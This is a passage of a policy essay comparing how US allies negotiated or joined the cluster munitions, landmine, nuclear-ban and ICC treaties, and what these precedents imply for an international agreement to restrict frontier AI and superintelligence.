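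The article does not mention transit, foreign stockpiles or assistance, so governments have interpreted it differently. In December 2008 the US State Department told its embassies that American forces could continue combined operations with treaty members. The department's *Demarche to NATO and Coaltion Partners on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) interprets the article as forbidding allied personnel only from using the weapons or directly requesting them. It also reports that NATO's Military Committee had found the article flexible enough for allies to keep cooperating. In another cable that month, the US government claimed that the article covered transit, storage and use in a member's territory.

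Many members read the article more narrowly. By September 2011, according to The Monitor, at least 17 members and signatories had said that it does not permit deliberate assistance with prohibited acts. Four of them belonged to NATO: Hungary, Iceland, Norway and Slovenia. Eight other states had made ambiguous statements, and Australia, Britain and Canada disagreed. The Monitor does its research for the campaigns against these weapons, so its sorting of the ambiguous statements calls for some caution, but the differences it quotes between governments are real.

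Australia's defence department said its personnel could help plan an operation that might involve cluster munitions, and could supply it with intelligence or logistics. The Dutch government planned to place national restrictions on its troops if a coalition's rules permitted the weapons. Earl Turcotte, the diplomat who had led Canada's negotiating team, resigned in 2011 because he thought his government's draft law would let Canada "aid and abet" further use of the weapons.

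The dispute over storage also continued after Dublin. Democracy Now!'s *Cables* (2010) reports that Britain allowed the United States to store cluster bombs on British soil, citing an American embassy cable written six months after Britain signed the treaty. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2010) demanded strict parliamentary scrutiny of any such permission. The ICRC considers both transport and foreign stockpiles on a member's territory inconsistent with the treaty's purpose. Britain failed to get the word "host" into the treaty but apparently kept hosting the weapons, at least for a time.

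### Why one group won its clause

The two negotiations differed at nearly every step.

| Step | Nuclear ban, 2017 | Cluster munitions, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington wanted from allies | A vote against the mandate, then absence from the talks | Protection for joint operations |
| Allies that negotiated | The Netherlands, alone in NATO | Most of NATO, Australia and Japan |
| Main request | A clause to reconcile the prohibitions with NATO commitments | Permission for joint operations and for hosting non-members |
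| Response | Most delegations refused | The conference accepted joint operations but not hosting |
| What the allies gave up | Nothing, because the Netherlands did not sign | Most or all of the cluster munitions they still had, with no transition period for using them |
| Result | One vote against | Washington expected at least 20 of its 25 NATO allies to sign |

The Netherlands took part in both negotiations, so diplomatic skill does not explain much of this. In Dublin its delegates got a solution for joint operations, which they had called "indispensable".

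The number of allies helped in 2008, because other delegations could not dismiss the problem as one country's difficulty and allies could divide the work of drafting and persuading. But numbers alone would not have saved the Dutch amendments. If every umbrella state in NATO, along with Japan, South Korea and Australia, had come to New York and voted no, the text would still have passed by 122 votes to 29, a majority of more than two-thirds. A larger allied group might, however, have persuaded other states to accept softer wording.

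The allies' readiness to sign seems to have mattered more. In 2007 Britain, France and Germany had endorsed a declaration that promised a treaty by the end of 2008. British campaigners and former generals pressed their government to accept a strong one, and Brown gave up weapons that his delegation had spent days defending. The organisers could therefore expect a concession to bring in members. The organisers in New York had little reason to expect this. The Dutch had said in 2016 that an effective ban needed the support of the nuclear powers, and no change of wording could have secured that support while those powers stayed away. A milder clause might have weakened the treaty without winning a Dutch signature.

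Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons also had different roles in the alliance. The State Department argued in its cable that the United States would find it harder to meet its security guarantees without cluster munitions. Even so, many allies could give up their own and fight beside American forces that kept them, an arrangement that Article 21 protects. Umbrella states could not renounce nuclear weapons in the same way while relying on them for their own defence, and an exception for that reliance would have permitted much of what the nuclear ban's supporters wanted to end.

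The Dutch may have asked for something that even the larger group could not get in 2008. The Dublin conference refused to write permission for hosting into the treaty, although Britain badly wanted it and many allies shared the concern. If the Dutch temporality clause would have let American bombs stay in the Netherlands for a time, it was closer to that failed request than to the British request that succeeded.

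Finally, the Dublin organisers wanted allied states to join more than the supporters of the nuclear ban in New York did. According to Borrie, the Irish knew in the last week that they would have a treaty with or without Britain. But they had reason to believe that a British refusal would make it harder for other states with stockpiles and American alliances to join. Those states could destroy their weapons if they joined. In New York the supporters' main aim was to stigmatise nuclear weapons, so a clear prohibition mattered more to them than one additional NATO member.

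These explanations overlap, and two cases are too few to separate them. I think the allies at Dublin succeeded mainly because they were ready to sign and their request left the main prohibition standing. The Dutch had neither advantage, so their failure is weak evidence against negotiating in general. Dublin is better evidence in favour, but an ally that stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty would not have needed Article 21, because the ban on assistance would not have applied to it. The clause protected the alliance because so many allies intended to join.

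### Whether such clauses hollow out a treaty

Critics of Article 21 think the allies won too much. At the Dublin Diplomatic Conference, Venezuela warned that the article would create two classes of members, those that complied at once and those that could still resort to cluster munitions. The conference record also includes campaigners' complaint that states there were negotiating on behalf of the United States, which had chosen not to attend.

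Among the critics, the Cluster Munition Coalition accepted that governments wanted to shield their troops from liability for unintentional assistance in joint operations. Human Rights Watch argued in a May 2008 memorandum that governments could do so without changing the ban on assistance, by recording an agreed meaning of "assist" during the talks, making declarations when they ratified, or defining the term in national law. Members of other treaties had already reconciled similar bans with joint operations.

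After seeing the national laws, the ICRC also objected to broad exceptions. New Zealand's law protects a soldier who merely takes part in joint operations, but other laws, adopted or proposed, could let soldiers train to use cluster munitions or transport them for a partner. The ICRC feared that broad exceptions would contribute to continued use, and that other states would see members banning the weapon for themselves while helping their partners use it.

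But the ICRC also reports that a limited number of states saw the clarification as critical to joining. Without it, some allies might have stayed out and kept their own stockpiles, though nobody can know how many, and the declarations that Human Rights Watch suggested might have satisfied some of them. The critics' objection is strongest where the article is vague. Allowing work in a joint headquarters leaves most of the ban intact, but permission to store a partner's weapons would let those weapons remain in a state that had banned them. The negotiators did not settle whether storage was allowed, so each government could interpret the article in its own favour.

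### What a clause for frontier AI would have to settle

In a hypothetical treaty, members agree not to train or use frontier models that have not passed agreed safety tests, and not to help anyone else do so. The protector does not join. One of its allies wants to join but asks for a clause modelled on Article 21.

**Joint operations.** If American officers in a shared headquarters used an untested model to sort intelligence reports, wording like the third paragraph of Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions would let allied officers keep working beside them. But it is harder to tell who has used a shared model than who has used a cluster bomb, because an allied officer who types a question into the system is using the model as much as an American colleague is. The clause would have to state whether members may enter queries, read the answers, or supply data from their own sensors.

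The treaty could let allied personnel use the systems that the protector provides in a joint operation, but forbid the ally to install an untested model in its own forces or to request one when a tested alternative is available. This rule might still be hard to follow, because developers can replace a model without changing what an officer sees on the screen. The treaty could not oblige a non-member to announce the change, so the ally would need a separate promise from its protector to do so.

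Data centres raise a similar problem to the British bases. A company from the protector's country may own a data centre on allied soil, but the building would normally be subject to the ally's law, so the ally could not easily claim that it lacked jurisdiction. A rule for stored weapons would not be enough, because the same chips might train a prohibited model one month and run a hospital's booking system the next. The clause would have to distinguish between training a model and running one, and specify who reports large computations and who may inspect them. It would also need a rule for sites that the protector's armed forces lease.

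Leaving hosting out of an AI treaty would probably do more damage than it did in Dublin, because a data centre could carry out the training that the treaty restricts, while a stored bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. If one member allowed this training, developers could move their largest runs there. Other members would have good reason to demand an explicit rule, even if that made the treaty harder for the ally to sign.

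Article 21 offers little guidance on evaluation results, apart from its duty to tell partners about the treaty. Suppose the ally's testing institute, bound by a confidentiality agreement, finds that one of the protector's models can help a novice attack a power grid. Other members would want a warning, but the full results might teach an attacker what to do, and some members might be the protector's rivals. The clause could require a short warning about the type and severity of the danger while letting the institute withhold its methods. Because a developer can use test results to improve an untested model, the clause would also have to state that safety testing does not count as forbidden assistance.

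The protector might stop sharing its models if it disliked the warning rule, so the ally should ask about this before proposing any wording. The ally should also consider what it can offer the other negotiators. In Dublin the allies gave up weapons of their own. An ally without a frontier developer could instead offer inspections of the data centres on its soil, skilled testers, or controls on exports of chip-making equipment. A broad exemption for hosted data centres would rule out the inspections and remove much of the other negotiators' reason to make concessions.

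## The case for concluding an agreement without the protector

In 1996 and 1997 Canada, a NATO member, led a campaign for a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States joined the final talks, failed to get the exceptions it wanted and did not sign, though most of its allies did. The treaty is the best precedent for allied states that might conclude an AI agreement without Washington.

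### What a group gains by going ahead

Negotiators usually have to change an agreement's text to win a powerful state's signature, and that state may still not join. In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed mining rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, largely to meet American objections. The United States signed the revision, but its Senate has never approved it. At the Rome conference of 1998, the United States obtained several safeguards in the statute of the International Criminal Court and then voted against the statute. Such concessions can help bring in other states, as when Germany, Britain and Japan joined the Law of the Sea convention after the 1994 changes. But the members are bound by the weaker rules even if the state that wanted them never joins.

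A treaty may also change what governments consider acceptable before the strongest states accept it. The political scientist Adam Bower asked in his doctoral dissertation, *Norm development without the great powers*, whether a treaty can do this when the most powerful states reject it. In his later book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*, he examines the treaties that banned landmines and created the International Criminal Court, and finds that both have had substantial effects without the United States. E-International Relations' *Review* calls the book a challenge to scholars who think that great powers alone determine whether global governance succeeds.

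Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can keep cooperating after a dominant power declines, because existing institutions give them information about one another and make new agreements easier to negotiate. This offers only limited support to governments going ahead without their protector, because Keohane was explaining how institutions survive. Building a new one against a dominant power's wishes is harder, since the members must first find the money, staff and inspectors themselves.

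Finally, the absent power may change its mind. France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, although the United States and the Soviet Union were parties from the start. A state can also change its behavior without joining. China told the International Campaign to Ban Landmines that it had five million anti-personnel mines in 2014, compared with an earlier estimate of 110 million, according to ICBL (2016). The Mine Ban Treaty may or may not have caused such reductions.

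### How the landmine talks left Geneva

Governments first dealt with landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which operates by consensus. In May 1996 they revised its protocol on mines, but the new version only limited how armies could use them. That October, Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted to go further. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most delegations at the end of the meeting by inviting them to return about a year later to sign a complete ban.

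Only governments that accepted the treaty's aim had a reason to take up Axworthy's invitation, so opponents could no longer block a text by withholding their consent. A core group of states worked with campaigners and international organisations to build support region by region. The number of governments in favour of a binding ban grew from about fifty to more than a hundred, according to a brochure from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017).

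Washington did not dispute the goal of banning landmines. In December 1996 the General Assembly passed an American-sponsored resolution that urged states to "pursue vigorously" an agreement to do so. But American officials favoured negotiating in the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, they often pointed out that more than half of its 61 members had not committed to signing Canada's treaty, and that these states accounted for at least half of the world's past landmine activity. This was a serious argument, because a ban that left out most of the big producers and users would miss much of the problem. Yet the consensus rule made the Conference unlikely to produce anything soon.

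### Oslo, September 1997

On 18 August 1997 the United States announced that it would take part in the last round of talks, in Oslo from 1 to 19 September. Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty* called this an eleventh-hour effort to influence the draft. Before the decision, the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* reported that many supporters of a ban would rather the United States stayed away than came to make large changes.

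The American delegation wanted an exception for the Korean Peninsula, where mines helped defend the border with North Korea. It also wanted to keep anti-tank systems that contain anti-personnel mines. The draft exempted devices that protect an anti-tank mine from tampering if they were part of the mine, linked to it, attached to it or placed under it. The Americans proposed adding "or near", which would have let them keep three of their systems. They also asked for stricter transparency rules. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, Washington also wanted a right to leave the treaty if it came under attack.

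When the conference refused the Korean exception, the delegation proposed a nine-year deferral of some obligations instead. The treaty already gave members ten years to phase out their mines, so the two periods together could have delayed compliance by up to 19 years, according to The Spokesman-Review.

The other governments turned this down too. The conference could decide by vote, and the Acronym Institute reports that the United States withdrew its proposals rather than force a vote it knew it would lose. On 17 September President Bill Clinton announced that he would not sign. Garamone (1997), writing for the American military's news service, reports that Clinton cited his responsibility for the safety of American troops and called the mines along the Korean border a key part of its defence. The conference accepted the final text the next day.

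By holding firm, the other governments got a treaty that has no exception for Korea and leaves out the words "or near". Article 19 forbids reservations, the declarations by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. A member may withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the war ends. Washington had asked for roughly the opposite rule on withdrawal. Axworthy said that the governments at Oslo "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

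The other countries probably could not have secured American participation on reasonable terms. Michael Leveck, whose veterans' organisation ran the American campaign coalition, was fairly convinced that American officials had known the other countries would find their terms unacceptable. His view is not conclusive, since he was a disappointed campaigner. But an exception for one dangerous border would have encouraged India, Pakistan and others to ask for their own.

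Joyce and Black (1997) reported in *US scuppers global landmine ban* that nearly 90 countries, including Britain, backed the treaty text. In December, 122 governments signed it in Ottawa. They included 14 of NATO's 16 members, all except the United States and Turkey, as well as Japan and Australia. Greece signed although the Arms Control Association had expected it to stay out.

### Why the allies signed this treaty and not the nuclear ban

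Most of the allies that joined the landmine treaty later refused even to discuss a nuclear ban in New York. The most likely reason for the difference is that they did not depend on anti-personnel mines, their own or America's, for their security. South Korea did depend on them, and it stayed outside the landmine treaty. It is the most useful comparison because the treaty and the protector were the same and only the ally's dependence on the weapon differed. Turkey also had military reasons for staying out in 1997, since it had mined its borders and was fighting Kurdish insurgents, but it joined six years later.

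The allies were also much closer to Washington on policy. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said he had ordered a ban on long-lived mines 18 months earlier and that American forces had since destroyed 1.5 million of them. He planned to destroy the rest by 1999, except those in Korea. An ally that signed was therefore going further in a direction its protector had already chosen. The nuclear ban, by contrast, went against a NATO policy the allies had all endorsed.

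Public pressure also helped. Princess Diana, the best-known supporter of a ban, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and Joyce and Black report that people hailed the treaty as a tribute to her. A European government that refused to sign that month would have had to explain its refusal to voters, and it had few reasons to give for needing the mines.

Russia's apparent weakness also mattered. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland all eventually joined the treaty, then gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it because they wanted mines for a possible war with Russia. This fits the South Korean case. Governments renounced the weapon when they thought they could do without it, and their own view of the threat seems to have mattered more than American opposition.

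In joining the landmine treaty, the allies accepted a legal risk that they later refused to accept in the cluster munitions treaty. Both treaties ban assisting others in prohibited acts, but the landmine treaty has no clause allowing joint military operations with states outside it. Several allies addressed such operations in national declarations instead.

### American and Russian allies inside the nuclear ban

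A few states with nuclear-armed partners did join the nuclear ban. Thailand and the Philippines have defence commitments with the United States, and Kazakhstan belongs to the Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization.

| Ally | Partner | Signed | Ratified | Nuclear-weapon-free zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | United States | 20 September 2017 | 20 September 2017 | South-East Asia, in force since 1997 |
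| Philippines | United States | 20 September 2017 | 18 February 2021 | South-East Asia, in force since 1997 |
| Kazakhstan | Russia | 2 March 2018 | 29 August 2019 | Central Asia, in force since 2009 |

All three took part willingly. Thailand, whose diplomat had chaired the 2016 working group, voted for the mandate and the final text, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Thailand later worked with Ireland to show that the ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty complement each other. ICAN's *Philippines* reports that when Foreign Secretary Alan Peter Cayetano signed for the Philippines, he said, "We have no need for nuclear weapons."

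That sentence would contradict an umbrella state's official defence policy. SIPRI (2023) counted 31 countries that relied on American nuclear protection in April 2023, or at least accepted the weapons as part of their alliance's deterrent. The total matches NATO's 28 members without nuclear weapons at the time plus Japan, South Korea and Australia, so it excludes Thailand and the Philippines, which are American allies but have no defence policy that relies on American nuclear weapons.

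They also had little left to give up. Members of the South-East Asian zone had already promised not to develop or manufacture nuclear weapons, in a treaty that ASEAN, the regional organisation, describes as permanent. The 1987 Philippine constitution declares a policy of keeping the country's territory free of nuclear weapons. When the Philippines let American forces store equipment at its bases in 2014, the agreement excluded nuclear weapons, so the United States had accepted the main restriction three years before the ban existed.

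Kazakhstan's reasons for joining the nuclear ban treaty were more painful. The Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in the north-east of the country, and Kazakhstan ratified the treaty on the 70th anniversary of the first one, according to ICAN's *Kazakhstan*. In the 1990s, it had also given up the warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union. Kazakhstan joined even though Russia has far more ways to hurt it than the United States has to hurt Thailand. Kyrgyzstan, another member of the Russian-led alliance, signed in September 2025, which gave the treaty the support of a majority of the world's states, according to The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board*.

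Some conflicts between treaty membership and the alliance remain. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* judged Kazakhstan the only member to have broken the treaty's ban on assistance in 2024. Russia has long tested missiles on a range it leases there, and a ban on assistance can cover such cooperation. A protector may more readily tolerate an ally's membership if the ally keeps cooperating as before, but the treaty is then worth less.

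The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* found that 29 of the 30 allies that rely on American nuclear weapons still opposed the ban in 2022. The exception was Australia, which had stopped opposing it but had not joined.

### A coalition of middle powers to prevent superintelligence

The AI proposals mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive work. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025), from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, sets out the boldest plan that does not wait for US support. It relies on middle powers and proposes a binding agreement to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Middle powers here are states with real diplomatic, economic or technical weight that are not great powers, though scholars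 have never agreed on the term (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

They begin by arguing that a middle power that can neither win the AI race nor stop it may have to make a "Vassal's Wager", allying itself with a superpower and hoping that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning. An earlier paper from the group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. On this view, loyalty brings an ally no lasting benefit, because a protector with superintelligence would no longer need the ally. This is the best reason in the AI literature for an ally to risk a quarrel with Washington now.

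The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 30% of world output but have less than 10% of the population. To reach the population threshold, they would need India, or about four countries the size of Indonesia or Brazil. A coalition without America's rich allies would need nearly every other economy outside the United States and China to reach the GDP threshold. The plan therefore depends on allied states joining with other populous countries.

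Members would submit their own AI development to inspection and limits. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member's research crossed agreed red lines, members would respond together, first with tighter export controls and then with targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, a member could treat dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right of self-defence.

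Amadori and colleagues want members to act together so that any retaliation falls on all of them. Delaying the start serves the same purpose, because no government has to confront a superpower while the coalition is still small. As the coalition grew, the disadvantages of staying out would grow too. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have little choice but to join as well.

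But sharing the burden of retaliation works only for trade, not for defence. India could buy some of the goods that American tariffs kept out of the United States, but it could not replace American troops in Estonia or South Korea. In their summary of the plan, Amadori and colleagues offer no substitute for an American guarantee. A right of self-defence against one's own protector would also be hard to reconcile with any alliance. If a NATO member claimed the right to attack an American data centre, Washington would probably not keep promising to defend it.

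### The MIRI draft, which starts with the superpowers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would be its first leaders, and the aim would then be for every other country to join. Scher and colleagues don't think either government is worried enough to agree to it yet.

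The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because otherwise developers could build stronger models without using more chips.

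Only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Non-members would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes, against any state close to building superintelligence. A government that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it would remain subject to the same measures.

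An American ally would not have to choose between this treaty and its protector, because the United States would also be a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure could encourage states to join, but they do not say what kind of security. The ally would have little control, since the treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could amend the text without a vote of the other parties. Compared with the middle-power plan, joining this treaty would be less likely to anger the ally's protector, but the ally would have much less influence over the rules.

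The draft nevertheless shows why the superpowers could not do this alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, another developer might reach the frontier within a couple of years.

Amadori and colleagues say their coalition could adopt MIRI's articles on verification, but it would have to rewrite parts of them first. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the two countries would supply the auditors who work inside high-risk organisations. A coalition formed without the superpowers would have to find those people elsewhere, and most of the relevant expertise is in American companies.

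### What campaigners and researchers proposed in 2026

By 2026 ControlAI was seeking support from the protector as well as from its allies. In June its founder, Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the middle-power plan, appealed to Americans in the online magazine Persuasion. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti 2026) called on the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and to work with other countries on an agreement. Miotti argued that time is running out, because better algorithms and smaller chips could make superintelligence development impossible to monitor.

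In Canada, ControlAI has asked the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on superintelligence. Members of Parliament from several parties, at least seven senators and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed the campaign. A Canadian foreign minister could repeat Axworthy's 1996 invitation. But every government that came to Ottawa then could contribute by destroying its own mines, whereas the countries at an AI conference without the United States and China would have few frontier training runs to stop.

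Some researchers think that the superpowers might join for selfish reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that a pause would harm the state that agreed to it, and argues that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium. If that is right, middle powers would not have to coerce Washington, and their treaty could give it a ready-made text to sign when it decided that a pause was in its interest. The paper also reports the sceptics' reply that, shortly after tens of thousands of people signed a call for a ban in October 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba set out a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment.

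Others would have middle powers protect themselves rather than try to restrain the AI race. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting...* (2026) advises them to secure access to frontier AI and to build factories, robots and semiconductors that the leading states will need. It also advises those with nuclear weapons to keep the ability to strike back after an attack. Middle powers would then use this leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, recommends "sovereign AI" strategies that let a country influence, develop and use the technology in its own interest. An allied government could pursue either course without signing anything that Washington opposes, but neither would limit what the frontier companies build.

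### Retaliation, free riding and dependence

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht criticizes the middle-power plan. He praises Amadori and colleagues for being honest about what it would require, but thinks their account shows why it would fail. He calls it "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps". Once members had begun to isolate a superpower, they could not easily retreat, and Washington could reward the first one that did. That departure would weaken the coalition and make it easier for the next government to leave.

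The best evidence of how real this danger is comes from how protectors have treated disobedient allies. The landmine treaty did not provoke the kind of response Leicht expects, but it also didn't threaten anything Washington valued as highly as its AI companies.

Free riding is a second weakness. Preventing superintelligence would benefit every country, including those that stay out and keep trading with the United States, so each government would prefer others to impose the embargo. Mine clearance doesn't have this problem, because a country that clears its own minefields protects its own farmers even if its neighbour does nothing. The proposed trade restrictions are meant to punish free riders, but a coalition with a fifth of the world economy would leave them plenty of other customers.

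Dependence on American technology also makes the first step painful. Members that restricted imports of AI services from outside would cut their own companies, hospitals and armed forces off from the best models, which they could not quickly replace. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match this.

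The United States also depends on its allies, since no one can make the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Leicht accepts that countries in the semiconductor supply chain have leverage, but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". Washington could also interrupt Dutch production in return, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California.

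Leicht's last objection is that campaigners who openly try to constrain the United States from abroad make Washington more hostile to any international rules, including modest ones. The landmine campaigners ran less of this risk, because Clinton shared their goal and they were asking him to go further. The present administration, by contrast, rejects global governance of AI altogether.

### An agreement about the members' own territory

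Allied states could still copy the landmine treaty more closely by limiting an AI agreement to what each member controls. They could agree to test frontier models before public bodies buy them, report serious accidents to one another, and apply the same rules to large training runs in data centres on their territory. Each member would benefit somewhat even if few others joined, and none would have to sanction the protector. The United States could stay out, as it did of the landmine treaty in 1997, and join later.

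The agreement would still affect American companies, which would have to meet the members' standards to sell to their governments. Leicht predicts that developers will seek the US administration's help whenever foreign rules become burdensome. He cites the EU's AI Act, parts of which Brussels has repeatedly delayed. A group of allies buying together would be harder to override than any one of them, as long as their requirements were modest enough that companies would rather comply than fight them.

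An agreement among the allied states alone would not apply to training runs in Texas or Shenzhen. It could still give a government much of what it wants if its main fear is unsafe products in its hospitals and ministries. It would not do the same for a government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone, which would have to persuade Washington and Beijing or accept the far greater risks of trying to force them.

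## What protectors do to allies that join anyway

An ally considering even a modest AI agreement has to guess how the United States would respond. The best evidence is how it treated members of the International Criminal Court. After 2002 it cut military aid to dozens of them but spared NATO and its other major allies. New Zealand did lose an American defence guarantee in the 1980s, but over ship visits rather than a treaty. By August 2026 American officials had drafted a warning over AI, but they are not known to have punished any state for joining an AI agreement.

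### The campaign against the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It can try citizens of states that have not joined if the crime took place on a member's territory, so an American soldier serving in a member state could in theory be tried there. The court's statute took effect on 1 July 2002, and American diplomats worked to remove this risk one country at a time.

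The United States relied on Article 98 of the Rome Statute, under which the International Criminal Court may not ask a state to surrender someone if that would break certain international agreements. It asked governments to sign new agreements promising not to hand over Americans without US consent. The EU answered that the article protected arrangements such as those for troops stationed abroad, and could not exempt all of a country's citizens.

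In the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which President George W. Bush signed in August 2002, Congress barred military aid to members of the court starting in July 2003. The act exempted NATO members, Taiwan and "major non-NATO allies", a legal category that included Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The president could waive the ban for a state that signed an agreement, or whenever he thought the national interest required it.

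On 1 July 2003 the administration suspended about $47 million in military aid to 35 countries, including Brazil, Peru and South Africa. In December 2004 Congress extended the threat to some economic aid. By May 2005 the State Department had announced its 100th agreement.

Washington did not treat all 35 alike. Colombia, whose army was fighting guerrillas with American help, signed an agreement within three months. Bulgaria, Slovakia, Slovenia and the three Baltic states did not sign, but Bush lifted at least part of the ban for them in November 2003. They were about to join NATO and were helping in Iraq or Afghanistan.

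The United States put a different kind of pressure on the exempt allies. In June 2002 it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia. It relented only when the Security Council agreed to protect peacekeepers from prosecution by the International Criminal Court for a year if their countries had not joined the court. The Council renewed this protection in 2003. In 2004, after photographs emerged of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the United States could not get the votes for another renewal and dropped its request.

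The aid cuts soon hurt the United States as well. General Bantz Craddock, who commanded American forces in Latin America, told Congress in 2005 that he was losing contact with officers in the region and that China was among those filling the gap. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the policy to the United States shooting itself in the foot. Congress exempted military training from the ban that year and lifted the ban on the remaining military aid in January 2008.

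No state left the court during the campaign. Mexico joined in 2005 although the law did not exempt it, and Japan, which was exempt, joined in 2007.

### Who refused and who signed

Political scientists have used the campaign to study why governments keep promises. This is usually hard to study because states mostly join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, so their later compliance proves little. Judith Kelley's *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007) addressed this problem by using the campaign as a test, since governments that had already joined the court suddenly faced a new penalty from a third party for staying loyal to it. Kelley compared states that signed the American agreements with states that refused, and asked whether court membership and respect for law at home helped to explain the difference, alongside a government's material ties to the United States.

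Kelley found that many governments refused both because they valued the court itself and because they valued keeping their commitments in general. Refusal was more common among members with a strong rule of law at home. If Kelley is right, a protector's leverage depends partly on what an ally has already signed, because a government that has ratified an agreement has a commitment to keep as well as a policy to defend.

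Irfan Nooruddin and Autumn Lockwood Payton studied the same agreements as a case of economic pressure in *Dynamics of Influence in International Politics* (2010). They asked which governments signed when each had to weigh the aid it might lose against its obligations to the court. That choice depends partly on the size of the threatened loss, and $47 million spread over 35 countries is not much, so a government willing to lose its share could still give in to a larger threat.

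Campaigners' figures fit Kelley's account. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court counted 102 agreements at the end of 2006. Of the court's 104 members, 46 (about 44%) had signed one, compared with almost two-thirds of the states outside the court. The gap does not prove that membership caused refusals, because states that liked the court were more likely both to join it and to refuse to sign.

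Not every state that refused risked losing aid. By a rough count, 26 of the 58 members without an agreement belonged to NATO or were major non-NATO allies, so their aid was exempt from the law. Others, such as Switzerland and Sweden, received no significant American military aid. Only the remaining refusals, by poorer states in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa, are evidence that governments will accept a loss to stay loyal to an agreement they have joined. Few of those states relied on the United States for their defence as Japan or Poland does.

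### Sanctions on the court's own staff

More recently Washington has punished people who work for the court instead of its member states. In 2020 the first Trump administration imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues over an investigation in Afghanistan that could have extended to American personnel. President Joe Biden lifted the sanctions the next year. Trump issued a new sanctions order in February 2025, after the court had sought the arrest of Israel's prime minister, and by the end of that year his administration had sanctioned 11 judges and prosecutors. They included citizens of Britain, Canada, France and Slovenia, all NATO members.

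The sanctions freeze any assets the officials have in the United States and bar American companies from serving them. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, told *Le Monde* that American firms had closed his accounts and that ordinary banking services in Europe had become hard to use. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.

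Allied governments objected, but mostly in words. In February 2025, 79 members of the court issued a joint statement defending it. Britain, Canada, France and Germany signed, but Australia and Italy did not. The EU has a "blocking statute", which can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions, but it did not apply the statute to these sanctions in 2025. In April 2025, while hosting the Israeli prime minister, Hungary announced that it would leave the court. Hungary was on good terms with both Israel and the Trump administration, so its decision is a poor example of an ally giving in to pressure.

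The United States has not sanctioned Canada or France for belonging to the International Criminal Court. But like the court, an AI treaty would need staff, and its data centre inspectors would find it hard to work if US sanctions cut them off from American software or bank cards. Washington could therefore damage the body that runs the treaty while keeping its relations with member governments largely intact.

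### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

New Zealand's Labour party won the 1984 election with a promise to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. In early 1985 David Lange's government refused a visit by the USS *Buchanan*, a conventionally powered destroyer, because the US Navy would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons, as was its usual policy.

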